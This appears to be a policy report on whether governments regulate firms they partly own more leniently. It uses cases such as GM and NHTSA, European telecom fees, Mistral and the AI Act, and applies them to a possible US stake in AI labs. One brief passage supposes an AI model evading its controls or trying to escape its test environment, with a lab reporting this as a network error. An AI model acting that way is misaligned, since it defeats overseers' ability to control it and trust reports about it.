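The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, is a closer case. By one account, it resisted federal environmental laws for years, and regulators and judges repeatedly ruled against its Tellico Dam until it got Congress to exempt the dam.

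Fines are also less useful against a firm the public fully owns than against one in which the government holds a small stake. If a regulator fines a city's water utility, the public pays, and nobody can threaten to close the utility. But if the US government owned 5 percent of OpenAI and fined it $100 million, the government would collect the fine and lose about $5 million on its shares.

A government that owns shares in a lab would be more tempted to avoid ordering it to delay or withdraw a model than to avoid fining it, because a fine brings in money and an order doesn't. Someone looking for leniency toward a partly owned lab should therefore look at investigations and orders before fines.

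### Nuclear reactors that changed hands

A company's owner can also affect how safely it operates, whatever the regulator does. After American states restructured their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to make money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same period. Safety improved after the sales, and the sold reactors generated more electricity.

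One likely reason is that an independent producer loses revenue whenever a reactor shuts down, while a utility with regulated prices could often recover its costs from customers. Better management may have made the reactors safer and more profitable.

Most of the reactors' sellers were private companies, so this was not a test of state ownership. An exception was the New York Power Authority, a public body that sold two reactors in 2000. It was not a test of leniency either, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervised the reactors before and after the sales and owned none of them.

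Hausman's result weakens one assumption behind the case for public votes on a lab's board, which is that owners who want profits will take more risks. But the result may not apply to AI labs, because a reactor's owner pays for a shutdown, while a lab may pay for only a small part of the harm its model does.

### State-owned firms in China

Chinese governments both own large polluters and regulate them, so China should be a better place to test whether regulators protect companies their own government owns. Counts of punishments cannot answer this alone. In 2017 Zhejiang province forced 47,000 private workshops to change their practices and closed 2,690 others that used outdated technology, but it also had far more small workshops than state-owned factories. A fair comparison would require knowing how many violations each group committed, and lenient inspectors would not have recorded them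 all.

Eaton and Kostka (2017) argue that companies owned by the central government have protection that helps them evade environmental rules. Rank may be part of the reason, because the heads of the largest of these companies rank with vice ministers, and a city's environmental bureau may have to discipline someone far senior to its own director. Eaton and Kostka also found that environmental officials were becoming more determined and inventive in dealing with these companies.

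In 2013, the environment ministry publicly named and penalized 19 large companies for repeatedly faking figures on how much sulfur they removed from their emissions. According to Wang, the 19 included the country's five major power companies and its largest state-owned coal producer. The ministry was clearly willing to embarrass powerful state firms, but it may not have treated them more strictly than private ones. State firms ran so many of the big coal-burning plants that they would dominate almost any such list.

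*New evidence on the soft budget constraint* looks at emissions instead of penalties. It uses the pollution targets that China introduced in 2006, which were stricter in some provinces than others. Cities with heavily polluting industries cut their sulfur dioxide emissions substantially, but cities with many state-owned firms did not.

The title refers to a company's expectation that the state will cover its losses, which makes fines less of a deterrent. The result fits that explanation, but it would also fit if inspectors never imposed the fines. If state firms were already faking their sulfur figures, the true gap may have been larger.

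The closest Chinese evidence on small state stakes points in the opposite direction. *State capital participation and corporate environmental engagement* covers privately controlled listed companies that had some state capital, with 20,133 yearly observations from 2009 to 2021. State investment raised these companies' environmental spending and performance, partly by giving them more money to invest and partly by attracting more attention from journalists, analysts and internet users.

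State funds may have picked companies that were already improving, and the results don't cover penalties. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a minority stake makes a company careless. A government that bought into a lab might also have more people looking for its mistakes.

### General Motors and its competitors

The closest historical parallel to a government stake in a frontier lab is the US Treasury's holding in General Motors. The Treasury received 60.8 percent of the new GM in July 2009 in return for rescuing the carmaker, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*. The Treasury still owned 26.5 percent in January 2012, the Associated Press' *U.S. Regulator* reported. It sold its last shares in December 2013, and the Congressional Research Service calculated that the government recovered $10.4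 billion less than it had spent on GM.

While the US government owned part of GM, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated safety defects at GM and at rivals such as Toyota, Ford and Honda, in which the government had no stake. The Treasury held the GM shares and NHTSA is part of the Department of Transportation, so the owner and the regulator were already in different departments. But both departments answered to President Obama, who counted GM's recovery among his achievements.

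In August 2009, four people died near San Diego when the accelerator stuck in their Lexus, a Toyota brand. Toyota then recalled millions of cars because their accelerators could stick or get trapped by floor mats.

In February 2010, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood told a House subcommittee that anyone who owned a recalled Toyota should "stop driving it". He withdrew the remark the same day, but Toyota's shares had already fallen. Reason's *The General Motors Scandal May Be Worse Than You Think* later called the remark reckless and asked whether the administration had examined GM as hard as Toyota.

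NHTSA fined Toyota $16.4 million in April 2010 for reporting sticking pedals at least four months late. In December, Toyota agreed to pay $32.4 million more over two other recalls. It paid another $17.35 million in 2012, and Ford paid the same amount in 2013. GM appears to have paid no fine of this kind while the Treasury held its shares. NHTSA fined GM $35 million in May 2014, five months after the Treasury sold its last shares in the company.

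The case against Toyota was strong, even though that record looks suspicious. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation into what it had told the public and regulators about the defects. Brookings' *Capture by Main Street* argued that NHTSA might have been too soft on Toyota, partly because the recall left out some cars that were the subject of a lawsuit over faulty electronics. Toyota also faced pressure from outside the president's party. Darrell Issa, a Republican who later criticized NHTSA over GM, said his committee had taken on Toyota in a "very, very bipartisan fashion".

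NHTSA was also slow to act against Honda. In late 2011 or early 2012, two NHTSA employees asked Honda about gaps in its reports of deaths and injuries, but the agency took no action until Honda admitted in October 2014 that it had left out about 1,700 claims. That delay is hard to explain if the government's GM shares made NHTSA harsh toward GM's rivals.

In May 2011, a facility crashed GM's new plug-in car, the Chevrolet Volt, in a test for NHTSA and parked the wreck outside. The wreck later caught fire and burned the cars around it. NHTSA learned of the fire on June 6, but the public did not hear about it until Bloomberg reported it on November 11. David Strickland, the head of NHTSA, had not mentioned the fire when he testified to a House subcommittee in October.

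The agency opened a formal investigation on November 25, after a battery that engineers had damaged on purpose caught fire. On December 6, LaHood said the Volt was safe, about six weeks before the investigation ended.

Republicans on the subcommittee suspected that the government was protecting its investment. At the January 2012 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Jim Jordan, argued that Obama depended politically on GM's success (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Volt Vehicle Fire*, 2012). Jordan also pointed out that the administration had been negotiating new fuel-economy rules with carmakers during the months of silence.

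Strickland testified under oath that nobody had told him to hide the fire and that his engineers needed the time to find its cause. He told Jordan that he would have informed the public "fairly soon" if Bloomberg had not done so.

That was a weak answer, although the delay didn't clearly put anyone in danger. Only about 6,000 Volts were on the road. NHTSA knew of no fires after real crashes, and it rarely opened a formal investigation without such incidents. GM strengthened the structure around the battery, and NHTSA tested the change. Mike Kelly, a Republican congressman who owned a GM dealership, even complained that the agency should have called GM on the day it learned of the fire.

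Obama also had a reason unrelated to the shares to want the Volt to succeed. He wanted a million electric vehicles on American roads by 2015, and buyers of other companies' electric cars could get the same $7,500 tax credit.

Tesla, in which the government owned no shares, is a rough comparison. NHTSA opened a formal investigation in November 2013, about six weeks after the first road fire in a Model S. That was much faster than with the Volt, but Tesla's fires happened in public, and video of the first one was soon online.

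Government ownership also brought GM unwanted attention. Congress held a hearing about a fire that hurt nobody, and GM's chief executive had to testify. The hearing might not have happened if the government had not owned a quarter of the company.

A far more serious GM defect went unnoticed throughout the Treasury's ownership. In Chevrolet Cobalts and several other models, a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition key, shutting off the engine and disabling the air bags.

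GM knew of a problem with some switches as early as 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall*. It began recalling cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million in the United States. Investigators have linked the switches to more than 110 deaths.

The Federalist's *GM Sure Recalled a Lot of Cars Right After the Feds Sold* (2014) pointed out that GM's recall came two months after the Treasury sold its last shares in the company. Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) reported that Peter Flaherty of the National Legal and Policy Center had asked Congress to examine whether government ownership had influenced the response. The Fiscal Times' *Did the Obama White House Protect GM?* (2014) compared Toyota's fine with a 2010 letter in which NHTSA told a congressman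 that it had too little evidence to investigate stalling Cobalts.

The Treasury had a financial interest in avoiding a recall. At the time of The Federalist's article, GM expected its 2014 recalls, not all of which were for the ignition switch, to cost $1.7 billion. The Treasury's share of a bill that large would have been about $1 billion when it owned 60.8 percent of GM and about $450 million when it owned 26.5 percent.

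But a lawsuit explains the timing at least as well as the share sale does. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt discovered that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. It is less clear why GM then took most of a year to order the recall.

NHTSA's record before the GM rescue is the best evidence against blaming the government's shares for the agency's inaction. In September 2007, an NHTSA employee proposed investigating air bags that had failed to open in Chevrolet Cobalts and Saturn Ions, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal that November, 20 months before the Treasury owned any of GM.

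Panel members misunderstood when the air bags were supposed to open, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015). One investigator argued that similar cars had similar complaint rates. The panel wanted someone to keep watching the problem, but the employee responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over.

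So the shares cannot have caused the original refusal, though they could have discouraged officials from reconsidering it. In February 2010, two employees read a report on another Cobalt crash, and neither passed on its findings. Later that year, a colleague suggested reopening the case but gave up when the complaint rate seemed to be falling. In 2012 and 2013, GM sent 13 reports that may have involved the switch, but NHTSA staff read only one of them before the recall. GM had started sending most of its documents in a newer Word format, which the agency's software couldn't read.

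The software fault is unlikely to reflect favoritism, but one of the Office of Inspector General's figures looks more like it. From 2013 until the recall, NHTSA received 926 complaints about the affected cars, and the employee who screened them sent only 3 percent for closer review, compared with the usual 10 percent or so.

This comparison is weaker evidence of leniency than it looks, because auditors chose these cars knowing that NHTSA had missed their defect. Any defect that NHTSA missed, whether in a GM car or a Toyota, would probably have a low share too. A better test would compare all complaints about GM cars with all those about its rivals' cars.

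The Office of Inspector General blamed poor data, missing training and weak supervision. By 2014, one employee was screening about 330 complaints a day and spent only seconds on each. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) lists much the same failures, even though Republicans ran the committee and had an obvious political reason to blame the Obama administration's ownership of GM. It describes officials who didn't share information, didn't understand the cars and faced few consequences for mistakes. Neither inquiry was designed to measure the effect of ownership, so both could have missed a small effect.

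The Treasury's stake in Chrysler was closer in size to the proposed OpenAI stake. It owned less than 10 percent of the company from 2009 to July 2011. The stake evidently didn't stop NHTSA from opening an investigation in August 2010 into fires in older Jeeps, a Chrysler brand. The investigation moved slowly and ended in a compromise in 2013, two years after the Treasury sold its shares.

### What the numbers could show

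NHTSA publishes the complaints it receives (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024), so researchers could compare how many complaints it took to start an investigation of GM and of its rivals before, during and after the Treasury's ownership of GM shares. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. It would have to account for the Toyota scandal, which probably made drivers of every brand more likely to complain.

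Even a well-designed study might miss a moderate bias. In 2013, NHTSA staff proposed 56 investigations of cars and other light vehicles, and the agency went ahead with 24, or 43 percent. Suppose 10 proposals a year concerned GM, roughly in line with its share of car sales. Over the Treasury's four and a half years as a shareholder, there would be about 45 proposals, and NHTSA would normally investigate 19 of them. If favoritism cut that number to 15, it would be hard to rule out chance, which alone would produce a number that low about one time in eight.

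The GM case therefore gives little support to the claim that regulators go easier on firms the government owns shares in, but it can't rule out a bias that affected one case in five.

### From car defects to AI incidents

Researchers who repeated Konisky and Teodoro's study on AI labs in the United States would find few violations to count, because release review is voluntary and labs have few federal safety rules to break. Regulators there would more likely show leniency as officials did in the Volt and Cobalt cases, by waiting, saying nothing or deciding not to investigate. Researchers will have more enforcement actions to count in Europe as the AI Office uses its new powers to fine labs and restrict their models.

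Outsiders could also find evidence about cars that they could not find about most AI models. In 2007, after a fatal crash, a Wisconsin state trooper named the Cobalt's ignition switch as a possible reason the air bags had not deployed. The trooper's report drew on the wreck and complaints on NHTSA's website. The engineer in the 2013 lawsuit could take switches apart and compare them.

If an AI model evades its controls during a test inside a lab, the lab's records may be the only evidence. Outsiders can study what a released model does, but they can't examine its internals unless the lab publishes the weights. So they would have trouble telling whether a regulator had ignored a warning or never received one.

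NHTSA had the power to inspect carmakers' records to check their safety reports but had never used it. The head of its investigations office told auditors that it relied on the "honor system". According to NHTSA staff, some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire". An AI lab could as easily describe a model's attempt to escape its test environment as a network error. If the government owned part of that lab, officials would have a financial reason not to investigate the error.

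Technical ignorance could be a bigger problem in AI than it was at NHTSA, where employees who reviewed air-bag complaints had no training in air bags. AI testers who don't understand a new model may have to accept the lab's explanation of a worrying result. They might do that for every lab, but if the government owned shares in the lab whose explanation they accepted, a rival that had to wait longer could reasonably suspect favoritism.

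Written reasons for each decision would make that suspicion easier to check. NHTSA turned down 32 of the 56 proposals in 2013 and had no documented justification for 18 of them. If CAISI recorded why it did or didn't pursue each incident, an auditor with access to the labs' confidential data could compare CAISI's reasons in OpenAI cases with its reasons in Anthropic cases.

The auditor would still have few cases to compare. If each lab reported five serious incidents a year, CAISI would have made only ten decisions about OpenAI after two years, and the incidents might differ too much for anyone to say which ones deserved an investigation.

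## Do states shape licensing and market rules to suit their own firm?

A government that judges only a few incidents a year can still help its own company by writing rules that suit it. Researchers can study this more easily than decisions not to investigate, because rules are public and some of them set prices. But almost every rule also has a legitimate purpose, so finding that states with shares in a company write rules that help it shows only a correlation. To show favoritism, researchers also need evidence that the shares gave officials a motive and that the officials acted on it.

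### What phone companies charged their rivals

In the late 1990s, a new phone company in Europe had to pay the old monopoly a fee for every minute its customers spent calling people on the monopoly's network. National regulators had the final say over the fee, and in many countries the state still owned much of the old monopoly.

Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, compared phone network fees in the 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003, using 101 yearly observations. EU law required fees to reflect costs, but differences in population density, which drives much of a phone network's cost, explained little of the variation in fees between countries.

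They also scored each regulator from 0 to 12 for formal independence from its government. Regulators gained points for features such as fixed terms for their members or funding from industry fees. The average score was about 6.5. With a regulator of average independence, a fully state-owned company received 0.38 eurocents a minute more than a fully private one, when the average fee was 1.07. One more point of independence removed 0.34 of that advantage. Where the state owned nothing, the regulator's independence made no detectable difference, as one would expect if independence works by helping regulators resist pressure from an owner.

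Their preferred estimates imply these advantages at other scores and for a smaller stake:

| Regulator's independence score | Extra fee if the state owns 100% (eurocents a minute) | Extra fee if the state owns 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 6.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 7.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 8.5 | −0.31 | −0.10 |

The last row more likely reflects a poor fit of the model's straight line at the extremes than very independent regulators punishing state-owned companies.

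The raw figures for 2003 loosely match the model. The fee averaged 0.59 eurocents in the five countries where the government had sold all its shares and 0.72 in the six where it kept at least 40 percent. But France, where the state owned most of the phone company, had a lower fee than Spain, where it owned none. Finland, with a 19 percent stake, had the highest fee of all.

The main weakness is that the ownership result comes largely from comparing countries with each other, and governments that kept their shares may have differed in other ways that raised fees. When Edwards and Waverman compared each country only with itself over time, independence still mattered, but ownership and the other variables had changed too little for them to measure many of the effects. They tried to correct for hidden differences between regulators by replacing the independence scores with three groups, but this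 may not help much because the groups are based on the same scores. Formal independence is also an imperfect guide to practice. Britain scored only 5.75, although most experts considered its regulator the best example in Europe.

*Regulation and state ownership* (2005), which covers European telecoms from 2000 to 2004, reports only weak evidence that companies with state shareholders got better fees, and the effect faded as regulators became more independent. An earlier study by Bauer, which Edwards and Waverman discuss, found higher fees under state ownership but no benefit from regulatory independence, though it had just 15 observations.

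A government that plans to sell a phone company has a plausible motive to write rules that favor it, because the company will sell for more if rivals are still paying high fees. The economist Michael Beesley, who advised on Britain's reforms, reportedly called privatization "the enemy of liberalization". If the US government took shares in OpenAI and planned to sell them when the company went public, rival labs might be most at risk in the months before the sale.

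The size of the effect should not be applied to AI. In the model, a 5 percent stake would raise the fee by about 0.02 eurocents, or less than 2 percent, but almost no country in the data had a stake that small. Also, no regulator sets a price that Anthropic must pay OpenAI. The study's more useful result is that state ownership was associated with rules that cost competitors money, even in some of the world's best-governed countries.

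### The German "regulatory holiday"

Germany's telecoms regulator scored 8 in 2003, so the model predicts that it would not favor Deutsche Telekom, the former monopoly. A few years later, the company got help from parliament rather than from the regulator.

Deutsche Telekom was spending about €3 billion on a fast fiber network for 50 cities. It asked the government to let it keep rivals off the network for the first few years so that it could recover its costs. The German state owned about 32 percent of the company at the time, according to DW's *EU Takes on Telecom Law* (2007).

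The law that parliament passed exempted "new markets" from regulation in principle, defining them as markets for products significantly different from those already available. The regulator could step in only if a lack of regulation would hinder lasting competition, and it had to give particular weight to investment and innovation. The law did not name Deutsche Telekom, but The In-House Lawyer's *Commission victorious in ‘regulatory holiday’ action brought against Germany* reports the European Commission's view that the law would in effect exempt the company's new network from competition.

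The regulator had called on Deutsche Telekom to let rivals use the network, and the Commission said the law went against the regulator's wishes, as DW reported. The Commission began legal action two days after the law took effect in February 2007. In December 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany in Case C-424/07. The case note *EuGH* (2010) lists breaches of three EU directives. Under those directives, the regulator, not parliament, had to decide whether a new market needed rules and how to balance investment against competition.

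State ownership and favorable treatment coincided closely here. A company asked the state, its largest shareholder, for an exemption and got one over the regulator's objections. But the Court did not consider why parliament had acted, and it would have reached the same result if the state had owned no shares.

A wish to encourage investment in broadband is also a good explanation. The governing parties had promised an exemption for that purpose in their 2005 coalition agreement, and governments without shares made similar choices. In 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission freed private phone companies from most duties to share new fiber lines to homes. In 2009 Spain's regulator decided not to make Telefónica, in which the state then held no shares, offer rivals wholesale access to its fastest fiber services. So the shares may have made the German government more receptive, but they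 were not necessary for a decision like this.

Germany's Monopolies Commission, an independent body that advises the government on competition, has urged the state to stop being both regulator and shareholder of Deutsche Telekom. It recommended this in 2013, 2015 and 2017, according to DICE (2021), a competition economics institute in Düsseldorf. It did so again around the 2025 election, when the state still held 27.8 percent, as heise online's *Monopolies Commission calls for complete privatization of Telekom and Post* reported. The Commission also thought the state's shares helped the company borrow more cheaply than its competitors.

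A 2024 dispute provides better evidence of how a ministry can put pressure on a regulator. Rivals had accused Deutsche Telekom of building fiber where they were already building, to drive them out. heise online's *Fiber optics* describes internal documents that the newspaper Tagesspiegel obtained under freedom of information law. According to the newspaper, Stefan Schnorr, a senior official in the digital ministry, stopped the regulator from demanding detailed data on the company's plans. The ministry also reportedly had the regulator delete a passage that called the company's sales methods "aggressive".

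The ministry replied that it had coordinated with the regulator as part of its normal supervision, and that parallel networks can make economic sense in cities. The documents are much stronger evidence of interference than a regression, but they don't show that Schnorr was protecting the state's shares. The finance ministry and the state bank KfW managed the shares, not the digital ministry. He may simply have thought that a big national company would build fiber fastest.

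The 2007 law shows that separating the owner from the regulator still leaves the legislature able to write exemptions. If Congress moved a government stake in OpenAI away from the Commerce Department, it could still pass a law that exempted some models from testing. An exemption for "models already in use by federal agencies" would sound neutral but might mostly help one lab. Germany's exemption was in force for almost three years before the Court ruled against it, and the United States has no outside body like the European Commission that could take Congress to court.

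### Mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy

The US government has had a far larger financial interest in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac than it would have in OpenAI. The two companies buy home loans from lenders so that the lenders can make more. The government took control of both in September 2008 through conservatorship, in which a federal agency runs a troubled firm. The Treasury received preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9 percent of each company's ordinary shares for almost nothing. From January 2013 it also took nearly all their profits, which brought in about $130 billion that year.

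In the same month, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that favored loans these companies could buy over many others. After the financial crisis, Congress had required lenders to check that borrowers could repay. A lender whose loan met the standards for a "qualified mortgage" got protection from lawsuits over this check. One standard capped the borrower's monthly debt payments at 43 percent of income.

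CFPB's *Qualified Mortgage Definition Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2020) explains that loans eligible for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac did not have to meet the 43 percent debt-to-income limit. The exemption would last for each company until it left conservatorship or until January 2021, whichever came first. A lender could therefore get legal protection for a loan with a 45 percent ratio if Fannie Mae was willing to buy it, but usually not if only a private investor was.

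Private investors could also buy these loans and get the same protection, because a loan only had to be eligible for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. But those two companies decided which loans were eligible, so a competitor that wanted the protection had to follow their standards. It would be as if CAISI excused a model from further tests whenever it met OpenAI's safety standard. Anthropic could use the exemption too, but only by meeting requirements that OpenAI set.

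The CFPB expected private lending to recover and the exemption to matter less over time, but it was wrong. By 2017 the two companies had 71 percent of their main market for home-purchase loans, slightly more than before the rule. Private firms issued less than $20 billion of securities backed by new mortgages that year, down from $1 trillion in 2005. The bureau admitted that the exemption might be holding back private lenders, although investors might have stayed away even without it.

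The exempted loans also became somewhat riskier. CFPB's *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019) measured the share of borrowers who fell at least 60 days behind within two years. Among Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans above the 43 percent limit, that share rose from 0.6 percent for loans made in 2012 and 2013 to 1.0 percent for loans made in 2014 and 2015. For similar loans without the exemption, it stayed at 0.6 percent. These rates are low, but they don't suggest that the exempted loans needed less checking.

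There is no evidence that the CFPB wrote the exemption to increase the Treasury's income. The bureau is separate from the Treasury and gets its budget from the Federal Reserve, so it gained nothing from the companies' profits. Its stated reason was that the mortgage market was still fragile and most loans depended on these two companies or on federal insurance. A strict limit might have left many families unable to borrow. The bureau gave federally insured loans a similar temporary exemption.

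By 2020 the market depended so heavily on the exemption that ending it was difficult. The CFPB estimated that about 957,000 loans would be affected if the exemption expired without a replacement, according to NAHB's *CFPB Proposes Two Rules to Address GSE Patch* (2020). The bureau then extended it until a new general standard applied, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues Final Rule Extending the GSE Patch*. The new standard, which is based on a loan's price instead of the borrower's debts, fully replaced the exemption in October 2022. Both companies were still in conservatorship, so the government gave up this advantage while it still had most of its financial interest in them. That counts against favoritism as the main explanation.

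If federal agencies, hospitals and banks all relied on one lab's models, a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that interrupted their access, even if the government owned no part of the lab. A government stake could make this worse if it drew more customers to the lab.

### A road to a mine and a share of reactor profits

Governments rarely grant a permit and announce a related purchase of shares as close together as the United States did on October 6, 2025. That day, President Trump approved a road through northern Alaska to the Ambler mining district, and the White House announced that the Pentagon would invest $35.6 million for about 10 percent of Trilogy Metals, which owns half of the main mining venture there.

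The terms tie the government's profit to the road, because the Pentagon was also to get rights to buy roughly another 7.5 percent of Trilogy for a cent a share, which it could use only once the road was complete. It agreed to pay about $2.17 each for its first shares, and Trilogy's share price roughly tripled the next day. That gave the government a paper gain of about $70 million, largely because of its own announcements.

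Trump's support for the road predates the government's investment in Trilogy, so the timing is weaker evidence of favoritism than it appears. His first administration approved the same 211-mile road in 2020, when the government owned no Trilogy shares. The Biden administration rejected it in June 2024 because of the harm it could do to wildlife and Alaska Native communities. Trump ordered officials to reverse that decision on his first day back in office in January 2025, more than eight months before the investment. His administration also pushed ahead with Resolution Copper, a large Arizona mine that belongs to Rio Tinto and BHP and in which the government had no stake.

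The shares almost certainly did not cause the approval. The road made the shares attractive, and the administration bought in before the market could react. A private investor who bought shares knowing that a permit was coming might face an insider trading case. Here it is hard to say who was harmed, because Trilogy agreed to the price and the other seller was its partner South32. But a government that took a stake in OpenAI just before clearing its next model would also raise the question of whether it had traded on inside knowledge.

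Federal agencies reissued the road's permits later in October. The conflict of interest is more serious from now on because the road will take years to build. If inspectors found that construction was polluting a river and ordered it to stop, the government would have to wait longer to use its cheap purchase rights. The sums are small, and nobody has shown that inspectors care about them. Still, a reward that depends on finishing a project gives the state a direct reason to dislike delays, while ordinary shares would give it only an indirect one.

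The Westinghouse deal, announced on October 28, 2025, has a similar feature but involves much larger sums. Westinghouse designs nuclear reactors and is owned by the investment firm Brookfield and the uranium company Cameco. The US government agreed to arrange financing and help obtain permits for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors. In return, it would get 20 percent of whatever Westinghouse paid its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion, but only after the government had made final commitments to reactors worth $80 billion.

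If the right had taken effect and Westinghouse looked likely to be worth at least $30 billion, the government could also require the company to sell shares to the public by January 2029. The government's interest would then become a right to buy shares, worth about $2.5 billion if Westinghouse were valued at $30 billion, plus $200 million for each additional $1 billion in value.

Unlike an ordinary shareholder, the government would share in the gains from a successful reactor program under this arrangement but not in the first losses from an unsuccessful one. If Westinghouse stays below $17.5 billion, the government gets nothing from its interest but also loses nothing. A lab could offer a government the same kind of deal, which would give officials less financial reason to worry about an accident than a plain 5 percent stake would.

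The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors made by Westinghouse and its competitors. It approved the current design of Westinghouse's main reactor, the AP1000, in 2011, long before the deal. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. That goal suited Westinghouse, since the only large reactors that American utilities had recently finished were AP1000s in Georgia. But Trump set the goal five months before the government had a financial interest in the company, and the 18-month deadline applies to every applicant.

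The NRC's treatment of a competitor gives little support to the suspicion so far. In December 2025 its staff finished their safety review of a reactor from TerraPower, a company backed by Bill Gates, months ahead of schedule. The federal government was helping to pay for that reactor too, although it had no similar claim on TerraPower's profits. One quick review can't settle the question, and a better comparison would be with companies that receive no federal money.

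The president can pressure the NRC, and he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. But the NRC publishes its schedules and safety reviews, so outsiders could at least see whether Westinghouse's applications moved unusually fast. They can't check reviews of frontier models this way.

### France, Mistral and the AI Act

France is the only government that has openly tried to change the rules for large AI models while holding shares in a company that develops them. Its public investment bank, Bpifrance, joined Mistral's first funding round in June 2023, when the company was a few weeks old. That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on the AI Act, which EU institutions were still negotiating.

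The European Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would publish basic information about their models and face no penalties at first. The governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, not the underlying technology.

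Mistral wanted much the same thing. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly for regulating products rather than models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, warned that the Act could kill the company. His role explains Mistral's influence at least as well as Bpifrance's shares do, because he knew the officials and could make the case to them himself.

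The French state had little money at stake in Mistral, which was worth about €240 million after its first funding round. If Bpifrance held 5 percent, its shares were worth €12 million. Even if strict rules had destroyed Mistral, losing that sum would have been trivial for a government that spends more than €1.5 trillion a year across all its public bodies. If the holding mattered, it was probably less for its financial value than because ministers wanted credit for a French success, which is the political term P(d) in the formula.

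France's partners make useful comparisons:

- **Germany** had a developer of its own, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which announced a funding round of about $500 million that same November. The federal government had no known shares in it. The venture capital arm of LBBW, a bank owned by the state of Baden-Württemberg, local savings banks and the city of Stuttgart, was an early investor, but those owners did not speak for Germany in Brussels.
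- **Italy** had no known state holding in a developer of large general-purpose models and no company comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha.

A government therefore didn't need shares to take this position. Germany's case suggests that having a promising national company was enough, and Italy's suggests that a government might take it even without one. Worries about falling behind the United States and China could explain all three cases.

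But the comparison cannot show that the shares had no effect, because governments can sign the same paper and care about it to different degrees. France appeared to care more than Germany. Negotiators agreed on binding rules in December 2023, and President Macron criticized them within days. Germany announced its support at the end of January 2024, while France kept asking for changes almost until national ambassadors approved the text on February 2. France also had the stronger company to protect, so we would expect it to persist with or without Bpifrance's stake.

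The final law gave Mistral some of what it wanted. Developers of free, open models got relief from some of the paperwork, and Mistral's best-known models at the time were open. The strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In late 2023 that threshold probably covered OpenAI's GPT-4 but none of Mistral's models. Both provisions also helped other companies, including Meta, whose Llama models were free to download. But by one outside estimate, Mistral's Large 2 model was above the threshold by July 2024.

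In February 2024, weeks after the ambassadors' vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament were furious, because France had defended lighter rules as a way to build an independent European alternative to American companies. They suspected ministers had known about the deal. The French government denied this. The dispute was about lobbying and industrial policy, and no public document shows French negotiators citing Bpifrance's shares.

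The French state now has much more to gain or lose from Mistral. At the company's September 2025 valuation of €11.7 billion, a 5 percent holding would be worth €585 million, almost 50 times as much as in 2023. If France presses for concessions that Germany does not want, the shares will be a more plausible explanation than they were in 2023.

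## Does ownership tilt merger review and government purchasing?

France could not change the AI Act without persuading other governments, and most of the concessions it won also helped Mistral's competitors. A government can more easily help one company through merger decisions and contracts, because these apply to particular companies.

### How a merger review could help one lab

Suppose the US government owns 5 percent of OpenAI, and OpenAI wants to buy a company whose software most programmers use. The deal would make OpenAI $20 billion more valuable, partly because OpenAI could stop the software from working well with Anthropic's models. If merger reviewers clear the deal, the government gains $1 billion on its shares. If Anthropic tries to buy the same company, the reviewers could sue to stop it, or allow it only if the software stays open to OpenAI's models, even though they hadn't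 asked OpenAI for a similar promise.

American merger officials can more easily be lenient than harsh. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which share the work, usually have to convince a judge before they can stop a deal. If they decide not to sue, they rarely explain why. They can also hurt a company without going to court, by investigating until the buyer or the seller gives up, as when a startup is running out of cash and can't wait a year.

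The US government has already reviewed a deal that raised the value of its own shares. In September 2025, a month after the government took its stake in Intel, Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of new Intel shares and to develop chips with it. Intel's share price rose about 23 percent that day, which added roughly $2.5 billion to the value of the government's holding, counting the shares in escrow. The FTC cleared the investment in December. President Trump had dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March, leaving only Republicans. Still, Nvidia was buying only about 4 percent of Intel, and the FTC might well have cleared the deal even if the government had owned no Intel shares.

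A government can also become an owner through a review. The Trump administration has used merger approvals, export licenses and federal loans to negotiate ownership rights in private companies, according to Funcas' *Trump's Corporate Nationalism* (2025). It obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel through a national security review of Nippon Steel's plan to buy the company. Datta doubts that two of the share's powers, over planned investments and over moving jobs, have much to do with national security.

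The government owned no part of U.S. Steel when the review began, so ownership can't have biased it. But if a foreign fund wanted to buy a large part of Anthropic, officials could ask for shares as a condition of approval. Other labs would then have a reason to offer shares before their own deals came up for review.

### Takeovers in Europe

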